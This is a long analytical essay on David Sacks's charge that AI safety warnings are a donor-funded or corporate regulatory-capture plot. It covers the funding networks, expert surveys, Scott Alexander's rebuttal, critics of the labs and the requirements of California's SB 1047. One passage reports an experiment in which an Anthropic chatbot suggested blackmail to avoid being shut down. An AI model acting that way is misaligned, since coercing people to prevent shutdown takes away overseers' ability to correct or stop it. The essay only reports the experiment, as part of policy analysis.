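Sacks was already the White House's AI czar when the hosts set out the claim at length in the All-In episode *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside, US Steel*. They began with a recent warning from Anthropic's Amodei that AI might push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent. Sacks complained that nobody could know that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within two years. (Amodei had said half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs, within one to five years.) Sacks saw a pattern of frightening headlines,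 first about biological weapons, then about superintelligence, and now about jobs.

Calacanis brought in the money. He cited an article that put the sum at $1.6 billion and included a map of the organizations it had paid for, and he suggested that this was astroturfing, the creation of fake grassroots groups. Sacks then described a network with three main nodes:

- **The EA movement.** Moskovitz paid for Open Philanthropy, which in turn fed many groups that Sacks called "almost different fronts" for the same ideology.
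- **Anthropic.** Holden Karnofsky, who had set up Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz's money, was married to Amodei's sister Daniela, one of the company's founders.
- **The Biden administration.** Tarun Chhabra, whom Sacks called probably its most powerful official on AI, now worked for Anthropic. So did Elizabeth Kelly, the founding director of the government's AI Safety Institute.

He said the network wanted "global compute governance", meaning national and then international control over the chips and data centres that AI needs. He saw the same aim in Biden's executive order, the limits on chip exports and the international safety summits. He claimed that before Trump's election the country had been on course to pick two or three AI companies as winners, and that in return they would build left-wing values into their models.

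The personal links were mostly real, though some of Sacks's details were out of date. Karnofsky no longer handed out Open Philanthropy's money, as he had left in 2024 and joined Anthropic in early 2025. His move ties the company to its donors more closely than Sacks knew or said. Chhabra and Kelly joined Anthropic after leaving government, so their jobs there do not show that the company directed them while they were in office. An official can favour a future employer, but Sacks offered no evidence that either of them did. His only evidence for the bargain over left-wing values was the order's language on equity and some embarrassing pictures from Google's image generator.

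The hosts also disagreed about whether Anthropic was sincere in its safety warnings. Palihapitiya said the warnings were "pretty coincidental with key fundraising moments in Anthropic's journey", and asked whether the company believed them only when it was raising money. "I think they believe it all the time," Sacks answered, though he said it might time its press releases. He also accepted that AI had some chance of growing beyond human control, and said he thought about it constantly. He put the chance of China winning the AI race at perhaps 30 per cent and the chance of an existential catastrophe probably much lower.

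Calacanis tried to reconcile the opinions by saying that some people had grand ideas about saving the world, others had a financial interest and made use of them, and others wanted political power. His account is close to Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists theory, with a party-political motive added.

Sacks also criticized the donors' politics. He called Moskovitz a "hardcore leftist", citing his support for Chesa Boudin, the San Francisco district attorney whom voters removed in 2022. He said the funders were "Trump haters" who needed to be "Loomered", a reference to Laura Loomer, an activist who campaigns to get officials fired when she considers them disloyal. He wanted to expose the funders because he thought many Republicans did not realize who was behind the ideas they were hearing.

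### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks applied the argument to public opinion, accusing a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of spending $1 billion to make Americans distrust AI, according to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has spent years mapping groups concerned with existential risk. She traced much of their funding to Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn (an early employee of Skype), Vitalik Buterin (a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum) and Sam Bankman-Fried (the founder of the crypto exchange FTX, convicted of fraud in 2023). She said Open Philanthropy was by far the largest donor.

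Weiss-Blatt explained on X that two earlier summaries, of $500 million and $883 million, had left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Adding it brought the total to about $1.1 billion or $1.5 billion, so FLI's money makes up 57 or 43 per cent of the total, depending on the summary used. It came from a single gift of cryptocurrency by Buterin in 2021, and a charity can take many years to spend such a gift. A billion dollars is therefore a fair rough estimate of what donors had given to the cause, but not of what anyone had spent on publicity.

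As evidence that the publicity had worked, Sacks cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 per cent in the United States. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 reports the same figures, from an Ipsos survey, along with others he did not mention. Canada was at 40 per cent and the Netherlands at 36, and the American figure had risen by four points since 2022, while the donors were supposedly turning the public against AI. China differs from the United States in many ways besides the reach of EA grants, so the gap is very weak evidence that propaganda worked.

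The timing is also awkward for the claim. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that the donors aimed at elite institutions for most of the previous decade and only recently started paying for mass persuasion. FLI launched a programme for online videos in 2025, with a planned budget of $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got a little over 8,000 views for everything on its own channel in 2025 and early 2026, but 1.6 million for one video it paid an established creator to make. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required its creators to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society. When the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers working on AI safety, studied the public's worries about AI, existential risk came last, behind jobs and human relationships, though such campaigns could well change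 opinion later.

The label stuck anyway. Calacanis's newsletter covered the same story under the headline TWiST Ticker's *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex*.

### Where the money went

Grant records, company announcements and court filings give a better picture of the donors' influence than the headline total does. These are some of the main payments:

| Year | From | To | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
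| 2015 | Elon Musk | FLI | $10 million | Research on AI safety |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million | General support, with a board seat for Karnofsky |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | $55 million | Founding a think tank |
| 2021 | Buterin | FLI | $665 million | Unrestricted gift of cryptocurrency |
| 2021 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | Anthropic | $124 million | Shares |
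| 2022 | Bankman-Fried's companies and others | Anthropic | $580 million, of which FTX's group put in about $500 million | Shares |
| 2022 | FTX's charitable arm | Center for AI Safety | $6.5 million | Grants |
| 2022–23 | Open Philanthropy | Center for AI Safety | More than $10 million | General support and fellowships |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | RAND | More than $15 million | Research on AI and biosecurity |

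The funding was small in 2015, when one of the biggest donors was Musk, a friend of Sacks who is not generally seen as a leftist today. It grew as Open Philanthropy expanded, and jumped with the cryptocurrency boom of 2021. By then Bankman-Fried had become the largest single source of money committed to EA and longtermist projects, according to his introduction on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an EA careers charity. Longtermism is the view that protecting the distant future should be a moral priority. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, so although his money may have started some projects, other donors paid for the political campaigns that followed.

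Sacks's best evidence of influence on government is probably the last row of the table, which he did not mention in the episode. *Politico* reported in December 2023 that staff at RAND, an old and respected think tank, had helped draft Biden's executive order, including its reporting requirement for large models. Open Philanthropy also funded fellows, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, who advised congressional offices on AI. In the 2023 episode on the order, Sacks had blamed unnamed lobbyists from the big technology companies. The think tanks might have supported his case better, although the White House was free to ignore advice from donor-funded experts.

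Wealthy donors also had a real link to California's SB 1047, but only to some of its supporters. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund helped to shape the bill, according to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him. The Action Fund is the advocacy affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, a research charity that took money from both Open Philanthropy and FTX. Those grants went to the charity, so they don't establish who paid for the lobbying, but the Action Fund is unlikely to have existed without the charity. The bill had two other sponsors, a youth group called Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The latter is better known for campaigning for guaranteed incomes and against monopolies, so it would be an unlikely supporter of a plan to create one.

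In journalism, the main link is the Tarbell fellowship, which pays reporters to cover AI inside established newsrooms for up to two years. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile account, listed placements at Bloomberg, *TIME*, NBC News and *The Guardian*, among others, and said that much of the money came from Open Philanthropy. Readers should know about this funding, but it does not establish that donors dictate the coverage. Kevin Frazier, a Tarbell Fellow who interviewed Scott Wiener about SB 1047 for the legal publication Lawfare, later argued for federal preemption of state AI laws, the policy Sacks wanted.

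Much of the money paid for technical work that few voters will hear about. FAR.AI, a research group founded in 2022, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that it had raised more than $30 million from several funders. Its work includes finding weaknesses in AI systems that play games better than any human. Such research could produce reassuring or alarming results, and it is useful to companies either way.

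### What follows from the funding

Sacks's argument is sound in one respect. If every group on Weiss-Blatt's map could trace its budget to Moskovitz, the number of groups would be a poor guide to how many people had reached the same conclusion independently. A senator who hears the same warning from a think tank, a fellow in the next office and a newspaper should count it as fewer than three separate opinions if one donor pays for all three.

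Funding from wealthy donors would not show that the researchers are insincere. Donors look for researchers who already share their worries, and a sincere researcher would accept a grant as readily as a cynical one. Sacks did not point to anyone who had private doubts or changed their opinion after receiving money, and on the podcast he said more or less the opposite about Anthropic.

Even if wealthy donors had created the alarm, it would not follow that the warnings are false. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that the agreement of some wealthy people "isn't an argument against" a risk. Whether AI is dangerous depends on what the systems can do and how well anyone can control them, not on where Moskovitz gave his money.

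Funding can still distort a debate without anybody lying. Groups that conclude the risk is small may find it harder to get their next grant, and the most alarming result gets the most promotion. The Inquirer's article describes an exaggeration that an audience rewarded, though no donor appears to have asked for it. Drew Spartz, who makes videos on AI safety, published one about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it at first, but it got 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", using a detail from deep in the research paper.

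### Whether the donors served the labs

The two halves of Sacks's argument are hard to reconcile. In the first, a leading lab warns of danger to win protection from competitors. In the second, donors spread the warnings, but the evidence suggests they were not trying to protect OpenAI. When people with ties to those donors had power over OpenAI, they fired its chief executive and nearly destroyed the company. In March 2023 FLI had published an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. FLI and ControlAI have since campaigned against building superintelligence at all, which the leading labs say is their goal. OpenAI also opposed SB 1047.

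Sacks's best answer is that the favoured company was Anthropic. Tallinn led its first big funding round, and Moskovitz also invested. Karnofsky connects Open Philanthropy to Anthropic by marriage and employment, a link that predates the company. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who then worked at OpenAI. Anthropic also supports more regulation than its rivals do. It was the only major lab to endorse SB 53, California's later and milder safety law, according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*. Anthropic already runs extensive safety tests, so a rule that OpenAI opposes might cost Anthropic less than it costs its competitors.

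This version explains much more than the original, and the conflict of interest is serious. Moskovitz has promised to give away most of his fortune, but that only changes who benefits, since a more valuable Anthropic would mean more money for the causes he supports. (FTX's stake no longer matters here, because its bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024.)

The dates count against the idea that the donors' shares in Anthropic explain the alarm. Tallinn co-founded a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge in 2012, and Open Philanthropy was making grants on AI risk by 2015. Anthropic did not exist until 2021. It seems more likely that the donors already feared AI and invested in a company that promised to be careful than that they invented the fear to raise the price of shares they would buy years later.

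Sacks's billion-dollar total also depends on money that doesn't fit the motive he alleges. The Anthropic story fits Open Philanthropy's grantees fairly well, because many of them want testing and disclosure rules that Anthropic could accept. It fits FLI badly, because FLI wants a ban on superintelligence, which would wreck Anthropic's plans along with everybody else's. Yet FLI's windfall supplies roughly half of the total. Tallinn complicates this a little, because he co-founded FLI and also invested in Anthropic, but the ban would make his shares close to worthless.

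Some critics of the labs have almost the opposite worry. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and criticized its safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that advocates do not raise the alarm to help the labs, but that many are "too cozy" with them and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. In 2023, researchers at UCLA and Princeton found that many of the safety community's recommendations amounted to keeping the existing system of little regulation or self-regulation, as Semafor noted. If these critics are right, the donors' network did help the big companies, by asking too little of them. That kind of influence is hard to reconcile with Sacks's picture of donors trying to impose heavy regulation on the industry.

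### Mowshowitz's reply and the money on the other side

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI and takes the risk of extinction seriously, responded to the May 2025 episode almost line by line. He is hardly neutral, because he helped choose grants for a fund that distributes Tallinn's money. He called most of the attack "Obvious Nonsense" and said the grand conspiracy it described did not exist.

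His most useful point was that the hosts had merged several groups who disagree with one another. They used "doomers" for people who fear job losses, people who fear extinction, officials who wanted to keep chips from China and employees who wanted Google's pictures to be more diverse. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Anthropic was calling for a pause in AI development, he wrote, and Amodei had argued repeatedly that America must stay ahead of China. Many people worried about extinction thought Anthropic had sold out. The company had got SB 1047 softened and still declined to endorse it outright. Anthropic had hired Biden staff, but it also employed people with Republican ties.

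Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic had already finished a funding round shortly before Amodei spoke about jobs. That weakens Palihapitiya's suggestion about the timing of the warnings but doesn't refute it, because Anthropic raised another $13 billion that September. Anthropic raises money so often that almost anything it says will fall near a funding round, so the timing is poor evidence either way.

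Mowshowitz wanted the hosts to be more careful about motives, but he repeatedly accused them of lying, with little more evidence than they had against Anthropic. He also worked from a transcript that mostly did not identify the speakers and treated the four men as if they held a single view, so he missed Sacks's remark that Anthropic always believes its warnings. But he did notice that they had accepted several times that the existential risk was real, and he offered to talk to any of them, in public or in private.

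He also argued that the accusation of astroturfing was hypocritical coming from venture capitalists, since the industry was "massively outspending all worried people combined". If every research grant since 2015 counts, the donors' billion is more than the industry has spent on fighting AI rules in particular. He has a much better case if only political spending counts. Meta alone spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, though on all issues, not just AI. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. Meta put tens of millions into its own PACs, and Sacks started one after leaving office. At $100,000 a month, FLI's video programme would take more than 80 years to spend what Leading the Future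 had at launch.

The other side also received a political donation in February 2026, when Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

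## The reply that the warnings are sincere and independent

Sacks has called the warnings a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", as quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. If he is right, the alarm should come mainly from people who stand to profit from it, and it should have started when they did. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the fullest reply to the charge so far, Alexander (2026) argues that neither is true.

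Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist whose blog, Astral Codex Ten, has many readers in the EA movement. He is hardly neutral, since he helped Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee, write *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how AI might escape human control. He published the essay on 15 October 2026, after lab leaders had begun calling for slower development and commentators had described this as a trick to raise share prices.

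Alexander distinguishes three versions of the cynical story. In one, the companies advertise their product by calling it dangerous, since an AI powerful enough to kill everyone would seem able to do office work. In another, they want newspapers to write about extinction instead of plagiarism and water use. In the third, which is the most popular and the one Sacks tells, the government decides it can trust only a few well-connected companies with something so dangerous. He calls all three "clearly false".

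### Experts outside the companies

Alexander argues that experts with no company to promote are just as worried as those with one. His main evidence is a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently take away nearly all its power. About 72 per cent wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

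Those answers date from 2024. Grace has run the survey four times since 2016, and she explains her method in the *FAQ* of her research group, AI Impacts, mostly with figures from the 2023 round. That year the team invited everyone it could reach who had published in one of six leading AI research venues, about 20,000 people. The invitation offered payment and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15 per cent, or 2,778 people, took part. Grace says the other rounds were very similar.

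In 2023 the team randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. In the plainest version, respondents estimated how likely it was that future progress in AI would bring about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to something as bad as extinction. One wording had already produced a majority in 2023, so the majority in 2024 is not clear evidence that researchers had become more worried.

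Worried people may have been more likely to reply. Grace accepts that AI safety researchers probably were, but only 10.3 per cent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. People who had given the subject little or no thought gave the same median of 5 per cent. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, who had chosen to attend, gave a median of around 50 per cent before the event began. The two groups differed in other ways, but a survey full of activists would probably have produced a median closer to that audience's.

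The same finding makes the number less useful as a forecast. If people who can barely remember thinking about a question give the same answer as everyone else, the answer is partly a guess. Grace herself says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticized the framing. Some respondents may say 5 per cent when they mean something far smaller. But the survey is fairly strong evidence about who is worried, which is what Alexander needs.

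The AI Impacts survey is also relevant to Sacks's claim about donors, because AI Impacts has itself taken money from EA funders. Those funders helped pay for the survey, and the team paid people to respond, but the payment did not depend on their answers. It is hard to see how a few donors could have caused the same worry in thousands of researchers on several continents, many of whom had hardly considered it.

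Alexander's "just as concerned" claims more than this evidence supports. In 2023, researchers in industry and in universities both gave medians of at least 5 per cent, which shows that both groups were worried, but not that they were equally worried. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the lab staff that it would lead to explosive growth. This may be because people in the labs see newer models and know more, or because they have absorbed their employers' view of the product, but 25 interviews are not enough to establish which.

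Concern has still spread well beyond the labs. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development.

Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI and put the chance that it would destroy humanity at 10 to 50 per cent. Bengio, an academic, began giving similar warnings the same year. Alexander says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, which is true of Hinton only after he resigned. LeCun, who is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Alexander points this out, but it fits Sacks's theory just as well, since barriers to entry would hurt a new company like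 LeCun's.

Both worried laureates signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* in 2023, which put the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Amodei signed it too, so the statement is better evidence that the worry is widely shared than that it is independent of the labs.

The argument that warnings protect incumbents is harder to apply to people who gave up money to speak. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit. In September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). The researcher in that headline, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned from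 Anthropic, and Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions.

In his resignation posts, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon denied that the warnings are "a marketing stunt". He said that executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press to sound sensible, and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If the alarm were a sales technique, one would expect them to sound more frightened in public than in private. This is one man's account, but he worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

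### What the founders said before they had companies

Alexander's next argument is about dates. Several people who now run AI companies were giving the same warning before they had anything to sell:

- **October 2013:** Amodei, who did not yet work in technology, debated strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. The record runs to 62 pages.
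- **February 2015:** Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". OpenAI did not exist until that December.
- **July 2017:** Amodei, by then an employee of OpenAI, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he mainly worked on safety. He feared an arms race in which developers would let safety slide, and hoped to make them cooperate.
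- **July 2017:** Musk told a meeting of American governors that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". He had helped to found OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit, but he did not start his own AI company, xAI, until 2023.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, quotes Altman and Musk. Within days of his post, Altman published another asking governments to regulate the technology, eight years before he asked the Senate for a licensing system.

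These statements all but rule out the idea that the founders invented the danger to protect their companies, though someone who honestly feared AI in 2015 may later have noticed that the fear was useful. They also don't entirely clear the network that Sacks describes. Karnofsky, who went on to direct Moskovitz's giving, also took part in the 2013 debate, so the record that supports Amodei's sincerity also shows how early some of these people knew one another.

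This reply works better for Amodei than for OpenAI. Alexander quotes a *New Yorker* account of Page Hedley, a lawyer Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed that OpenAI avoid a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps by building a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. He recalled that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept returning to the questions "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" In Alexander's telling, Amodei led the safety faction and Brockman the business faction, and Brockman usually won. If so, a warning from OpenAI, Sacks's original target in 2023, might be sincere for some people there and commercially convenient for others.

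Amodei wanted the leading labs to cooperate years before he had shares in Anthropic, which is good evidence of his motives. But a sceptic should still be wary of the coalition itself, because a new company might have reason to fear an agreement among the existing ones about who may release what. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the companies' more recent request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", although they also wanted safety talks, with a different structure.

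### Whether a plot would make sense

Alexander's last argument is that a corporate plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". Remarks Trump made a month before the essay lend this some support. On 14 September 2026 Trump called the danger of AI taking over the world a hoax. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that, if strongly implemented, "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" (Shalev 2026, *Trump rejects the AI rules the AIs themselves asked for*). Trump meant to ridicule the warnings, but his question undermines Sacks's explanation of them, because rules that would bankrupt Anthropic are a poor way to protect it from competition.

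A company that tells the public its product might kill everyone also can't control the response. People may just as easily demand that the company stop as that it get a licence. If a lab only wanted to keep out start-ups, it could warn about fraud or Chinese spies with much less risk of losing its own business.

Still, one answer to Trump's question is that businesses have often asked for regulation that suited them, as Yandle found in Washington. A plot to use the warnings as advertising isn't obviously foolish either. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, cites the financial columnist Matt Levine's observation that a technology powerful enough to end the world makes a very good sales pitch. Even if the plot were foolish, people do carry out foolish plans. Alexander's point counts heavily against a long, carefully organized conspiracy, but much less against the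 possibility that executives say what they believe and are pleased when it also helps the share price.

The people accusing the labs have interests too. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) accepts that many well-funded groups are spreading the warnings and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. But he argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the claim that AI safety is a "psyop", and that they have their own reasons for wanting AI left unregulated. Those interests are relevant, but they can't show that Sacks is wrong, just as Moskovitz's grants can't show that Hinton is wrong.

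### Sincere people can still help incumbents

The best reply to Alexander accepts nearly everything he says. Yandle's Baptists were sincere, and their laws still made money for the bootleggers. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues similarly that fear of superintelligence drives decisions that make AI less transparent and more consolidated. Those effects would be just as serious even if everyone making the decisions were honest.

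Sincerity might make the problem worse. An executive who only wants profits will stop shutting out rivals when it is no longer profitable, but one who believes a careless competitor could end the world may feel obliged to continue. Karpf thinks each lab leader has persuaded himself that humanity's fate depends on his company developing very powerful AI first. Fortune reported that the investor Gavin Baker went further on *All-In* in August 2026, saying people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic could one day be the last private company in the world. Baker took this as evidence that Anthropic wanted only itself and the government to decide who could use very powerful AI. The claim about Amodei's view is second-hand, and Amodei responded on X, but Baker's fear doesn't depend on Amodei lying about the danger.

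Most of Sacks's argument therefore still stands, apart from the accusation of fearmongering. He predicts that fixed costs will burden small firms, that officials will gain political power over AI and that foreign developers will carry on regardless. These predictions are about the effects of rules, and nothing Alexander cites bears on them. The claim that companies or donors manufactured the alarm is weak, since the alarm is older than the companies and common among people who aren't paid by either group. Sacks had already conceded part of this when he said on the podcast that Anthropic believes its warnings all the time. A lab could still use a sincere fear to get a particular clause that hurts its rivals.

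The survey is also little help in choosing rules. The 72 per cent wanted more emphasis on safety *research*, which doesn't keep start-ups out of the market. A slowdown, by contrast, could entrench the current leaders or let others catch up, depending on who has to slow down.

### Critics who want regulation without the labs

Some critics share Sacks's suspicion of the labs but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but he did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The New Republic, a left-leaning magazine, ran the article under the label "Regulatory capture". Noah sees the danger of capture as a reason to keep the companies from writing the rules, while Sacks sees it as a reason to be wary of new rules.

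The New Republic had made a similar case that June in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building a God*. It argued that, "genuine or not", the grand talk of Amodei and Altman lets them present themselves as the only people who understand AI well enough to regulate it. This accusation is more careful than Sacks's because it doesn't depend on what either man believes. In *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, Aronoff (2026) thought the argument about sincerity suited the executives because discussing their character draws attention away from how to regulate their companies.

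Karpf, who teaches political communication at George Washington University, agrees with Alexander that the insiders mean what they say, but he doesn't think anyone should believe them. He calls them ideologues from the rationalist community, an online movement devoted to clear thinking that overlaps heavily with EA, and says they have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions. Sacks would agree with much of that, but he fears that they will get a powerful regulator. Karpf complains that they think too little of government, and fears that they will get no regulator at all. In his view they want the industry to regulate itself, or to reach agreements that governments then enforce, and the companies will drop any promise that becomes inconvenient.

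Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, compares AI regulation with drone regulation. The United States regulated drones through a long, boring process in which aviation experts studied the risk that one might hit a passenger jet or fall on somebody's head. Greenwood imagines a country that instead paid drone bloggers to worry about superintelligent dogs growing thumbs. The comparison works only if superintelligence is about as likely as the dogs, which is the point in dispute. But Greenwood's proposal, ordinary regulation by experienced officials, is close to the "federal software commission" that Sacks dreaded in 2023. Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, also wants outside oversight of the labs in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*.

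Researchers in AI ethics had been making a related complaint since 2023. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause that March, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, known for an influential paper on the dangers of large language models, replied that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and ignored people whom AI companies were already harming. They blamed longtermism for this, much as Sacks later blamed EA. They wanted to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. Such critics thought talk of extinction was drawing attention away from present problems, among which Scientific American listed discrimination, privacy and labour rights. They disagree sharply with Sacks about discrimination, since he treats concern about it as a way of building left-wing values into the models.

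The complaint about distraction is plausible for politicians and newspapers, whose attention is limited, but it doesn't describe researchers very well. In the 2023 survey, more than half of respondents also thought misinformation, authoritarian control and worsening inequality each deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

Gary Marcus favoured a new agency at the 2023 Senate hearing despite his fear of regulatory capture. He objects to treating worry about AI as a leftist cause, as Sacks did when he attacked Moskovitz's politics. The leftist label fits some donors but not the coalition that had formed by September 2026. Shalev described the socialist senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon sharing a stage in Washington to call for curbs on AI.

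Some of these critics accept some of the labs' proposals. When Altman suggested an American-led international body to set standards for safety tests, an op-ed on the website of the Economic Security Project, a group that campaigns against concentrated economic power, conceded that "the CEO proposing the referee also owns a team" but called the instinct right. A proposal can serve its author's interests and still be good, and it is usually possible to set up such a body without letting the CEO who proposed it choose who runs it.

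Keeping the labs out of drafting the rules creates its own difficulties. Aviation regulators learned from decades of accidents, while much of the knowledge about the most powerful AI models is held by the companies that built them. Karpf would have trusted a Harris administration to write the rules but does not trust Trump's, so for now he would rather slow the industry by fighting its data centres. Start-ups would also still face the cost of compliance, since an audit that takes six months and a team of lawyers is just as hard on them if an independent expert designed it as if OpenAI did.

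## SB 1047: what the bill required and who fought it

Until 2024 the argument about AI rules and competition was mostly hypothetical. Nobody had turned Altman's proposed licensing agency into a draft law, so each side could imagine the version that suited it. In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which set out specific thresholds, deadlines and penalties. The companies it would have bound had to take a position, and most of them fought it.

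### What the final bill required

The bill that reached Governor Gavin Newsom, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied only to very large models. Until 2027, a company had to comply if it did either of these things:

- trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost of more than $100 million in computing power
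- fine-tuned such a model, meaning that it trained the model further on new data, with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and at a cost of more than $10 million

The bill would have covered a new model only if it exceeded both the compute figure and the dollar figure. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the compute figures every year, but the dollar figures could rise only with inflation. State officials therefore could not have extended the law to a new model that cost $20 million to train without going back to the legislature. This limit bears on Sacks's 2023 prediction that rules written for large firms would spread to small ones.

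The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

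The developer of a covered model had these main duties:

- **Before training:** protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety plan that set out its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. The developer had to publish the plan, though it could black out trade secrets and dangerous details.
- **Before release:** test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records good enough for an outsider to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.
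- **Every year:** review the plan, send the state's attorney general a signed statement of compliance and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor and publish a redacted version of the report.
- **After a safety incident,** such as the theft of a model's weights: tell the attorney general within 72 hours.

The bill did not require an official to approve a model before its release, and a developer had up to 30 days after release to submit its first statement of compliance. This differed greatly from the licence Altman had proposed to the Senate, because a newcomer would not have had to wait for permission. It would have assessed its own model and been held responsible later if it had been careless.

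The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction, damages or a civil penalty. A court could impose the penalty only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation.

A clause on liability supports Sacks's argument more than anything else in the final text. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered, among other things, whether its safety plan was worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models. In 2024 those companies were OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and perhaps Meta, so their practices would have become part of the standard for anyone trying to catch up. Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, presented this as a merit, writing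 that the bill promoted "best practices already in use by leading companies", according to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a record of the bill's versions and committee analyses. A company that already does what a law requires spends less on compliance. But the leaders would have had to publish their plans, and a newcomer could have copied them.

The bill also protected whistleblowers. A developer could not prevent employees or contractors from warning the attorney general about a violation or a dangerous model, or punish them for doing so. It also had to give them an anonymous way to report problems inside the company. These rules would have cost a large lab very little money but made it harder for the lab to keep secrets.

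A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations and guidance. One seat was for someone from the AI industry, but no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. That member would have had to come from a company too small for the law to cover, or give up any stake in a larger one.

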